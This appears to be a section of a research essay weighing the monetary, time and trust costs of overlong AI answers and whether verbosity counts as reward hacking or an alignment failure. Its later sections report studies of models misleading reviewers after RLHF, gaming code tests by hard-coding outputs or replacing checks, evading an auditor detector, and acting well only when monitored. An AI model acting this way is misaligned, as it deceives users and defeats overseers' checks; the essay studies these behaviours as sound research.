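OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list shows GPT-6.2 Astra at \$8 per million input tokens and \$40 per million output tokens. The *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists the same prices for Anthropic's model. At that output price, adding 200 tokens to each of a million answers costs \$8,000.

Longer answers also raise the cost of later turns, because a chat model has no memory between turns and the system resends the whole conversation with each new user message. Suppose the million answers come from 100,000 conversations with ten answers each. The model processes the first answer again nine times, the second eight times, and so on, for 45 repeats per conversation. Over all the conversations, that adds 900 million input tokens.

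Caching makes rereading cheaper because the provider stores the keys and values for a while and charges less to reuse them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI charges \$10 per million tokens to cache text for 30 minutes and \$0.40 per million to read it back. In the table, each extra token enters the cache once and is charged at the lower price on every later turn. GPT-6.2 Sol is a cheaper model from the same price list.

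| Cost of the extra tokens | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Writing them | \$8,000 | \$2,000 |
| Rereading them without a cache | \$7,200 | \$1,800 |
| Rereading them with a cache | \$2,088 | \$522 |

Even without caching, the total for Astra is only about a cent and a half per answer, which no individual user would notice. At a billion answers a day, generating the extra tokens alone would cost \$8 million a day at list prices, although a provider's own costs are presumably lower.

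Rereading matters more for agents, which call the model again after every action. An agent that writes 200 extra tokens in each of 14 calls writes 2,800 extra tokens and rereads 18,200. Doubling the number of calls to 28 doubles the extra writing to 5,600 tokens but roughly quadruples the rereading to 75,600.

Energy is harder to estimate because neither company's price page gives figures for it. If a server draws 10 kilowatts and generates 5,000 tokens a second across all its users, each token takes 2 joules. At that rate, 200 million tokens take about 111 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American home uses in four days. This estimate depends heavily on the assumed speed, and if long answers halve that speed, the energy per token doubles.

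### Who waits, and for what?

Vercel, which resells access to models, lists 47 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, on its *GPT-6 Astra* page. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measured up to 69 tokens per second for Claude Fable 5.1. At those speeds, 200 extra tokens take between 2.9 and 4.3 seconds, which adds between 800 and 1,200 hours over a million answers.

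A person who reads the answer as it appears doesn't notice much of that delay. At 240 words a minute, a reader gets through about five tokens a second, so the model finishes long before the reader does. Padding therefore adds almost no waiting unless it comes near the start of the answer. The padded answer about bleach and vinegar has 22 words before the point, which take five or six seconds to read, and the reader may already have mixed the two.

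Hidden reasoning delays the visible answer, which can't start until the reasoning ends. A program that needs the complete answer before its next step must wait for every token, so padding anywhere delays that step.

The larger cost is readers' time. At the same pace, 150 unneeded words take about 38 seconds to read, or 10,400 hours over a million answers. If an hour of a reader's time is worth \$20, that is \$208,000, or 26 times the cost of generating the words. Even if people skip nine-tenths of the padding, reading the rest costs more than twice as much as generating all of it. A developer who looks only at the token bill will underestimate the benefit of shorter answers.

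Providers also charge more for faster responses. According to Anthropic, Fable 5.2 runs up to 2.5 times as fast in its fast mode, for double the price. OpenAI charges three times the standard rate for its Ultrafast service, rising to six times in March 2027, and takes 40% off for background requests that can wait up to eight hours. At current rates, the 200 million extra tokens cost from \$4,800 to \$24,000, depending on how quickly the customer needs them.

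Waiting can be worthwhile when the time goes into reasoning. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) assigns a dollar cost to mistakes and to delay, then looks for the model with the lowest total cost. On difficult mathematics questions, with delay ignored, reasoning models had the lower total cost once a mistake cost more than \$0.20. With delay priced at up to \$5 a minute, equivalent to a wage of \$300 an hour, they were generally better once a mistake cost more than \$10. At \$10 a minute, the threshold rose to \$100. Models have since become faster and more accurate, so these thresholds are out of date, but the method still works. It shows why a doctor checking a dose should accept a longer delay than someone asking for a film recommendation. It does not justify padding in the visible answer, which adds delay without making a mistake less likely.

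### Reasoning, answers and agent steps

A model's total token count combines hidden reasoning, visible text and, for agents, everything the model rereads between steps. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that the listed price of a token is a poor predictor of the final bill. The study ran eight reasoning models on 12 tasks and compared the cost of every pair of models on each task. In 32% of the 336 comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more in total. Gemini 3 Flash's listed price was 80% below GPT-5.4's, but its total bill was 38% higher.

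The 32% comes from the May 2026 revision, which covers agents as well. The first version, from March, had nine tasks without agents and found reversals in 55 of 252 comparisons, or 21.8%. One of its examples is a competition problem about a lottery, which both of these models solved correctly:

| | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden reasoning (tokens) | 461 | 11,749 |
| Visible answer (tokens) | 562 | 586 |
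| Price per million output tokens | \$14 | \$3 |
| Cost of the output | 1.4 cents | 3.7 cents |

The visible answers are almost the same length. Someone comparing only those would conclude that Gemini 3 Flash was the cheaper model by far.

To test whether reasoning explained the reversals, Chen and colleagues set the price of hidden reasoning to zero and recalculated the bills for the nine tasks. The average number of reversals per task fell from 6.1 to 1.8 out of 28. In the later version, the number of turns agents take is a second major cause, and some models take ten times as many as others on the same query.

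In the most dramatic result, Gemini 3 Flash cost 28 times as much as Claude Haiku 4.5 on one exam benchmark, despite its lower listed price. But the researchers ran Haiku without extended thinking, so the difference reflects that setting more than the models. *The Price of Thinking* (2026), a later study of reasoning settings, points out that Chen and colleagues ran each model at a single setting and analysed cost separately from quality. The additional spending may have produced more correct answers.

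Token use also varies from run to run. When the researchers sent the same competition problems to three models six times, the longest reasoning on a problem averaged 2.6 times the length of the shortest, and in one case reached 9.7 times. To measure how many tokens a length correction saves, a developer therefore has to average over many runs.

#### The same model at different settings

Many providers let the customer choose how much effort a model puts into a task. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.1 through its set of benchmarks at five effort settings. The model produced 13.1 million output tokens at the lowest setting and 143.7 million at the highest, and its score rose from 58 to 66. Going from the second-highest setting to the highest raised the score by only one point, from 65 to 66, but increased the cost per task from \$2.72 to \$3.76.

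The same tests show that extra output tokens can outweigh the savings from a price cut. Anthropic had reduced the price of cached reads by 75%, which saved about \$1.40 per task. But at the highest setting, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5 and cost 20% more per task.

Newer models don't always use more tokens. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra outperformed earlier models in several evaluations with substantially fewer output tokens, and that its estimated cost per task was lower even though each token cost more. Among older models, Nous Research's *Measuring Thinking Efficiency in Reasoning Models* found that open-weight models used 1.5 to 4 times as many tokens as closed ones, and up to 10 times as many on simple knowledge questions.

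In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on mathematics, science, terminal tasks and software repairs. On tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, where more effort couldn't raise the success rate, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

For GPT-5.6 Sol on software repairs, more effort raised the average cost per task from \$0.27 to \$1.24. The number of model calls rose from 14.7 to 28.4, and the charge for input rose from \$0.17 to \$0.60, so 43 of the 97 extra cents paid for rereading rather than new text. Some of the extra steps went to looking up the official fix for the problem, which was in the software's history, rather than to careful thought. The model did this on 75.0% of tasks at extra-high effort, compared with 15.9% at low effort.

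Turning reasoning off could be just as wasteful. Without reasoning, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low reasoning effort, and cost 4.58 times as much. A developer who penalises reasoning length in an agent should therefore measure the cost of the finished task, since the agent may use fewer tokens per call but make enough extra calls to raise the total cost.

Sun and colleagues suggest starting at the lowest setting and raising it only after a check finds the answer wrong. For every model and benchmark, this solved at least as many tasks as always using the top setting, and it cost less for most of the proprietary models. It works well where a program can test the result. Open-ended chat answers have no such test, and a checker with a length bias could send good short answers back for more work. The researchers ran each agent task only once per setting, so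 the costs for individual models are approximate.

These studies are a poor guide to how much extra output length bias causes. The effort setting changes token use without changing the model's parameters, so a biased reward model can't explain the difference between low and high effort. Reasoning may also grow longer during training for other reasons, such as GRPO's division by length. Reward-model bias acts most directly on the visible answer in chat, which was less than 5% of what Gemini 3 Flash generated for the lottery problem. To measure output inflation, a developer has to count visible tokens separately and then check whether the added ones helped.

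### More claims to check

An answer with more claims gives a reader more to verify and more chances to be misled. If each claim independently has a 98% chance of being right, an answer with ten claims has an 18% chance of containing at least one error. With twenty claims, the chance rises to 33%, even though accuracy per claim is the same. The rubric-trained medical answers in the fourth section followed this pattern.

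Checking the extra text automatically can cost more than producing it. Suppose that the 200 extra tokens contain five claims and that GPT-6.2 Astra checks them, writing 60 tokens about each. For a million answers, the checker's extra reading costs \$1,600 and its extra writing costs \$12,000, a total of \$13,600, compared with \$8,000 to produce the text. If the checker also runs one web search per claim, OpenAI's charge of \$10 per thousand searches adds \$50,000. Using GPT-6.2 Sol as the checker would cut the token costs to a quarter but leave the search costs unchanged. Most developers would check only a sample of answers, but the cost per checked answer would still rise with the number of claims.

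#### Longer explanations make readers more confident

People often can't check an answer and have to judge it from the text alone. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, tested how length affects that judgment. Participants saw a question with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was right. The questions came from a multiple-choice exam or a trivia quiz, and the answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a version of GPT-4o.

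In the main experiment on length, 179 people judged 40 questions each. The models wrote nine kinds of explanation, combining three levels of stated certainty with three lengths. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. The shortest explanations, at about nine words, gave only the answer and how sure the model was. Different participants saw the same question with different explanations, so the explanation's length changed while the answer's accuracy stayed the same.

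People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, at both steps, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The chance that a participant rated a correct answer above an incorrect one, where 0.5 is guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with no explanation. A statistical test gave moderate evidence of no difference.

The models' internal probabilities contained some of the information that readers lacked. In a first experiment with ordinary explanations, participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60 on the same measure, while the models' internal probabilities scored between 0.75 and 0.78. When Steyvers and colleagues selected the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal confidence, readers' judgments improved. A few words that accurately conveyed the model's confidence helped readers more than an extra paragraph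 of explanation did.

The participants mostly lacked expertise in the subjects, and those who took the trivia quiz were told not to look anything up. An expert, or a reader with time to follow up a cited fact, might get more from a long explanation. The long versions also contained additional reasons, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of padding, but it does show that people who can't check the reasons still take them as evidence.

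#### Training can make errors harder to catch

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models with PPO and had people judge outputs from before and after the training, with a way to check them. For reading questions, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right, using the source passage and an argument from the model. For programming, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it on their own tests.

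One reward model for the reading questions was trained on human judgments of such arguments, and another on Chatbot Arena votes. The programming reward was a rule that gave a point if a program passed the two easiest tests. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate | Wrong outputs accepted |
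|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely improved correctness, so most of the added approval was unearned. Reviewers spent no less time checking after training. They used the full three minutes on the reading questions both before and after, and their time on the programs rose slightly, from 540 to 558 seconds.

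The time limits probably made the problem worse. A passage averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take 15 minutes to read, so a reviewer with three minutes had to rely on the model's argument. But the limit was the same before and after training, so it can't explain the change. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled people far less often.

None of this shows that length was responsible. In one example, the trained model supported a wrong answer with a long invented quotation full of economic statistics, and a reviewer cited those statistics as the reason for agreeing. The same statistics could have persuaded the reviewer in a single sentence. Other arguments became more consistent after training, whereas the untrained model had started by defending one option and ended by defending the other. In programming, the rule did not reward length, and reviewers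 struggled because incorrect programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Cutting words would not have made those programs easier to check, but breaking them into named parts might have, even if it had made them longer.

### Can shorter reasoning hide something?

A written chain of reasoning lets a person or another model inspect how an answer came about, so developers have a reason to keep text that the user doesn't need. In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) split the usefulness of such reasoning into two parts. **Legibility** is whether a person can follow it, and **coverage** is whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output.

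Emmons and colleagues wrote a prompt that any capable language model can use to score both, and tested it on reasoning they had deliberately degraded. Several leading models then received high scores from this prompt on difficult benchmarks. The scores describe models in ordinary use, and the researchers present them as a complement to tests with models that try to avoid detection.

A length penalty can affect the two measures differently. In the lottery problem, for example, a player picks four numbers out of ten. To reach the answer of 116, a reader needs to know that 115 of the 210 possible draws win some prize, that one of those wins the grand prize, and that the requested answer is the sum of 1 and 115. Reasoning that states these steps has full coverage in a few lines. A penalty that counts only tokens would reward removing thousands of tokens of repetition around these steps, which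 would leave coverage intact and probably make the reasoning easier to follow. It would also reward removing the count of winning draws, which would shorten the reasoning by a dozen tokens but leave the reader unable to reproduce the answer.

There is little evidence on what length penalties do in practice. In the LessWrong runs from the previous section, policies with shorter reasoning became more faithful, which suggests that shortening doesn't always make reasoning less informative. Scoring legibility and coverage before and after training with a length penalty would show more directly whether the penalty had removed repetition or necessary steps.

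The cost of monitoring is a weak argument for shortening reasoning. GPT-6.2 Astra charges 40 cents to write 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and GPT-6.2 Sol can read them for 2 cents, plus the cost of its reply. Users, however, usually can't read the hidden reasoning they pay for or tell whether the task needed it. Sun and colleagues compare this to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair whose necessity the customer can't judge even after the car runs again, and argue that providers should make reasoning charges verifiable.

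## Should excess length count as an alignment failure?

An alignment failure is behaviour that departs from what an AI system's developers or users want. The term usually refers to things like deception or sabotage, so it may seem too strong for a chatbot that writes four paragraphs when asked to name the largest planet. Calling excess length an alignment failure could mean that the model ignored what people wanted, that training taught it to exploit a flawed reward, or that it is likely to do something more dangerous. One can accept any of these claims and reject the others, but all three require a way to measure excess length.

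### Measuring excess length

It is hard in general to know what a user needed. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, avoid this problem by using only prompts for which a short reply is plainly enough. Their benchmark, YapBench, has 304 English prompts: 60 empty or unclear messages (such as "..." or "help"), 126 factual questions, and 118 requests for one line of code. For each prompt, they wrote a minimal sufficient answer, meaning the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. They rewrote or dropped prompts when reviewers kept disagreeing about that answer.

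The score for prompt *i* is the number of characters beyond the minimal answer:

$$\text{YapScore}_i = \max(0,\; L_i - B_i)$$

*L* is the length of the model's visible answer and *B* is the length of the minimal one. For "Who wrote 1984?", the minimal answer is "George Orwell", so the reply "George Orwell wrote 1984." scores 12. A model's YapIndex is the average of its median scores on the three groups of prompts.

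They tested 76 models, including these seven:

| Model | Unclear message | Factual question | One line of code | YapIndex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 | 36 | 14 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 | 87 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 | 97 |
| GPT-4o | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 | 167 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 | 226 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 | 540 |
| GLM-4.5 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 | 1,427 |

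GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, was the least wordy of the 76 models. Newer models tended to write slightly more, but the correlation with release date was only 0.21 across 57 models, which could be chance. Turning on reasoning barely changed the length of the visible answers from GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5.

Excess length is also more than one trait. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, it fell by 95% on one-line code but more than tripled on unclear messages. One unclear message was just "42", and Gemini 3 Flash wrote about molybdenum, rainbows, Jackie Robinson and Spider-Man before asking whether the user had a question in mind.

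YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, because nearly any current model can answer its prompts. It leaves out hidden reasoning and covers only single messages with no earlier conversation. All the models it tested date from 2025 or before, so the scores don't describe today's assistants.

Borisov and colleagues also describe two measures from 2025. The verbosity compensation score, from Zhang and colleagues, records how often a model uses more words than necessary even when told to be concise. On some tasks GPT-4 did so about half the time, and wordy answers were often less accurate. ConCISE, from Ghafari and colleagues, has a language model compress the original answer in several ways and checks whether the meaning survives, so it needs no minimal answer for comparison. This catches repetition but would miss a reply full of unneeded facts, because cutting them changes the meaning.

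### Does excess length go against what people want?

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) gives reasons for both long and short answers. OpenAI wants the assistant to be thorough and to take on laborious tasks without complaint. It also wants the assistant to "avoid writing uninformative or redundant text, as it wastes the users' time". Another reason it gives for brevity is that developers usually pay by the token. The same section discourages excessive hedging and disclaimers. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list the main changes in an August 2026 revision, and length is not among them.

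The Model Spec illustrates this with a question about the capital of France. The approved reply is "Paris is the capital of France." A reply that covers the country's location, history and cuisine before naming Paris is a violation. If the minimal answer is "Paris", the approved reply has a YapScore of 26 and the violation 198. OpenAI's guidance therefore allows a few dozen extra characters. GPT-5.2's median of 49.5 on factual questions is only slightly wordy, but GPT-4o's median of 395.5 on one-line code is much harder to defend.

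YapBench and OpenAI's Model Spec partly conflict on how to handle unclear messages. YapBench's minimal answer is usually a request for clarification, while the Model Spec says the assistant should usually attempt the task and say what further information would help. Some of GPT-5.2's excess length on these prompts may come from following that advice. The Model Spec also treats some short answers as violations, such as an estimate of the number of piano tuners in Chicago given without an explanation, whereas YapBench has no way to penalise an answer for being too short.

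OpenAI's researchers treat compliance with the Model Spec as part of alignment. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested models on 596 prompts covering all its text-related sections, including style. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, and they attribute part of the rise to "genuine alignment improvements". They don't report a separate score for length, and the grader was a language model, which may be biased toward long answers.

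One objection to counting excess length as an alignment failure is that people need different amounts of detail, so no length is correct for everyone. That is a good reason to distrust a single word limit, but people also disagree about when politeness becomes flattery, yet flattery can still be a failure, and so can excess length. YapBench avoids the disagreement over length by using only prompts with a clear minimal answer, so its results provide little evidence about open-ended questions, where most of the disagreement is.

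Another objection is that a wordy style may simply be a product default. A company might want beginners to get an explanation with every command, and a model that provides one is doing what its developer intended. OpenAI sometimes presents length this way. When it updated GPT-5.5 Instant in May 2026, it promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" as an improvement in style and quality.

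If verbosity is only a default, it should give way to an explicit request for brevity, and the verbosity compensation results suggest that GPT-4's often didn't. Unneeded text that remains after such a request is a failure to follow the user's intent, whatever the developer preferred. Without a request, whether excess length counts as a failure depends on what the developer has said it wants. Redundant text from OpenAI's models does count, because the Model Spec discourages it.

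### Is it reward hacking?

The best-known formal definition comes from Skalse and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*. They compare a true reward, which captures what people want, with a proxy used in its place. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi')$$

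where *J* is a policy's expected reward. Let π write the padded answer about bleach from the first section and π′ the short one. The reward model scored them 1.4 and 1.0. If the padding leaves the reader even slightly worse off, the pair meets the definition. If the true reward ignores the reader's time, the two answers are equally good and the pair doesn't meet it. The classification therefore depends on whether wasted reading counts as a harm, and since OpenAI gives wasted time as a reason to be brief, it should count for OpenAI's models.

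Nearly every learned reward model meets this definition of hackability, however. Skalse and colleagues also proved that when the set of possible policies is rich enough, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant. Meeting the definition also doesn't show that a particular training run exploited the flaw.

A definition based on training is more useful here. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) define reward hacking in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* as optimisation that raises the reward model's score while lowering the true preference. In their experiments on length, true performance peaked early in training and then declined while the reward kept rising, which fits this definition well.

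But the result depends on which policies one compares. Ordinary PPO lengthened a Llama 3.1 model's answers from 142 to 341 tokens. Their ROUGE-L score, which measures overlap with reference summaries, still rose from 22.8 to 24.1, and GPT-4o preferred them to the starting model's answers 56.2% of the time. PPO seems to have improved on the starting model, but training continued past the point where the model was best. A developer who checks only the first and last versions could miss the reward hacking.

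Some added length is informative, so longer answers alone can't count as evidence of reward hacking. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which is how often an answer is both longer and worse than an alternative. The rate was 42% after ordinary PPO, 32% with a length penalty and about 15% with the best of the paper's own methods.

The same study tested whether length alone can identify hacked answers. Length alone had an AUC of 0.79, and a detector that used features of a reconstructed reward reached 0.88. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen hacked answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is guessing. Length is a useful warning sign, but it misses part of what separates exploitation from a legitimately long answer.

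Excess length can also be an ordinary efficiency defect. GRPO's division by answer length, for example, is a fault in the update rule, and a developer who mistook the resulting growth in length for reward hacking would try to fix the reward model instead of the loss. Verbosity can have other causes too. Zhang and colleagues found that it correlates with signs of uncertainty, such as the model assigning lower probability to its own words. The wasted text may still go against the user's intent in all these cases, but it isn't evidence of reward hacking until someone shows that the reward favoured it.

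A developer can check whether the reward model used in training favors padding by having it score padded and trimmed versions of the same answer. Outsiders usually can't, because companies don't release those reward models. A high YapIndex for a commercial model is therefore good evidence that the model writes unneeded text, but weak evidence about why. The developer also has to repeat the check whenever the reward changes. Lamparth and colleagues point out that existing definitions of reward hacking assume a fixed proxy, while adding a length penalty creates a new proxy.

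### Does excess length predict more dangerous failures?

If models that pad their answers were also more likely to deceive users or sabotage tests, response length would be a useful warning sign that is easy to compute. The most relevant evidence is in the auditing experiments by Beigi and colleagues, which covered length, sycophancy and code gaming. In code gaming, a model passes tests by hard-coding the expected outputs or altering the checks instead of solving the problem.

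The method trains two models against each other. A "Hacker" learns to write answers that get high scores from a fixed reward model. An "Auditor" is a small classifier that uses the reward model's internal activations to learn to tell exploits from good answers. As the Auditor trains, the Hacker learns to evade it. The trained Auditor then reduces the reward for suspicious answers during ordinary RLHF.

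Beigi and colleagues tested whether an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit could detect another. When it was trained on length and tested on sycophancy, or the reverse, the AUC was 0.75 to 0.77, close to the result when training and testing used the same exploit. When either exploit was code gaming, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62, not much better than guessing. The protection transferred similarly. An Auditor trained on length exploits cut the rate of sycophancy from 72.4% to 42.1%, and one trained on sycophancy cut the average answer from 347 tokens to 178.

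The likely reason is that both exploits use features that usually accompany good answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes sycophancy as arising from a dynamic similar to verbosity bias, but at "a higher semantic level", because reward models have trouble telling agreement from real help. Part of the pattern may also come from the type of text, since length and sycophancy both appear in ordinary prose, while code looks quite different.

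However, exploits in prose don't all look alike. *IR³* breaks a reconstructed reward into features and finds the ones that are unusually active on hacked answers. For length, it found 22 features in four groups: elaboration, restatement, unnecessary caveats and list-like padding. For excessive refusal of harmless requests, it found 19 features in groups such as stock refusals, hedging and safety phrases. The study describes these as distinct fingerprints, although caveats and hedges are similar. It didn't test sycophancy, so it doesn't contradict the transfer result, but it suggests that a detector built for padding won't catch every exploit.

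None of this shows that wordy models are dangerous. The Auditor compares answers within a training setup, but predicting danger would require comparing models. Transfer was also weakest for code gaming, the closest of the three to sabotage.

There is better evidence that code gaming leads to other failures. Training a Hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training one on sycophancy raised its rate of code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. Beigi and colleagues also cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to exploit a reward and then behaved well when monitored but pursued misaligned goals when unobserved. Those experiments concerned cheating on programming tasks. Tampering with a test is a far more blatant exploit than adding a paragraph, and it would be a mistake to assume that both have the same consequences.

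Researchers could directly test whether rewarding length leads to other failures by training several policies from the same starting model, each with a different length bonus, and measuring how often they flatter users or tamper with tests. If tampering rose with the bonus, excess length should be treated as an early warning. For now, it is a convenient failure for practising detection, because researchers know one of its main causes and can see the length of every answer.

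### Would the label blur the term?

*RH-Detect* (2026), a benchmark built from 11 public datasets, already treats "verbosity padding" as a form of reward hacking. Another of its categories is reward tampering, in which a model changes the code that grades it, for example by replacing a checking function with one that always passes. Both raise a score without doing the work, so grouping them by mechanism makes sense. But if a company reported a single "misalignment rate" that combined them, a drop in padding could hide a rise in tampering. The public might also stop taking the word "misalignment" seriously if it mostly referred to overlong answers.

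Developers who refuse to call padding an alignment failure would also have to explain why ignoring "be brief" isn't misalignment when ignoring a more important instruction is. It seems better to call the failure to follow intent an alignment failure, state its severity, and always count padding separately from deception or tampering. "Low-severity alignment failure" accurately describes unneeded text that a user or developer asked the model to avoid. "Reward hacking" should be reserved for cases where someone has shown that the reward favoured the padding.

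### A length measure that is harder to game

YapBench works as a measurement but would be a bad training target, because a wrong answer can get the best score, zero, if it is short enough. For the question "Who wrote 1984?", the reply "Jane Austen" scores zero because it is shorter than "George Orwell", while the correct full sentence scores 12. An empty reply also scores zero.

A safer report puts excess tokens next to correctness, completeness and stated confidence. Suppose a traveller asks which bus goes to the airport and when the last one leaves. The minimal answer is "Bus 40. The last one leaves at 23:10." Here are some made-up replies, with the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right:

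| Reply | Excess tokens | Correct | Complete | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both facts, inside a paragraph about the airport | 90 | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| "Bus 40. I think the last one leaves at 23:10." | 2 | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| "Bus 40." | 0 | Yes | No | 95% |
| "Bus 40. The last one leaves at 23:50." | 0 | No | Yes | 95% |

A target based only on length scores the last two replies highest, though one of them leaves the traveller stranded. It also penalises "I think", although those two tokens could prompt the traveller to check the timetable. OpenAI's Model Spec sensibly ranks a confident right answer first, then a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and, last, a confident wrong one.

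Now suppose a developer adds a length penalty and tests the policy on 1,000 such questions:

| Average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Excess tokens | 90 | 15 |
| Correct | 86% | 79% |
| Complete | 93% | 74% |
| Stated confidence | 84% | 88% |

The first row shows that 83% of the excess is gone, but the other rows show that the policy now leaves out more and makes more mistakes. Its confidence used to be 2 points below its accuracy and is now 9 points above. The developer can measure how much padding the penalty removed by comparing only the questions that both versions answered correctly and completely. If the excess on those questions fell from 90 tokens to 40, the penalty removed 50 tokens of padding per answer, not 75.

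Combining the four columns into one score would bring back the problem, since a policy could make up for wrong answers by writing shorter ones. Because the YapIndex uses medians, a policy could answer 51% of the prompts in each group at minimal length, add 10,000 characters to each of the rest, and still get a perfect score of zero. Borisov and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the longest replies.

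A policy can also move text to where YapBench doesn't count it. It could write longer hidden reasoning, or give half an answer and offer the rest in another message. A developer can catch both by counting every token until the user has what they asked for. The test set should also include requests that need detail, such as step-by-step instructions, so that a policy can't do well by being brief about everything. Borisov and colleagues plan to add such prompts.
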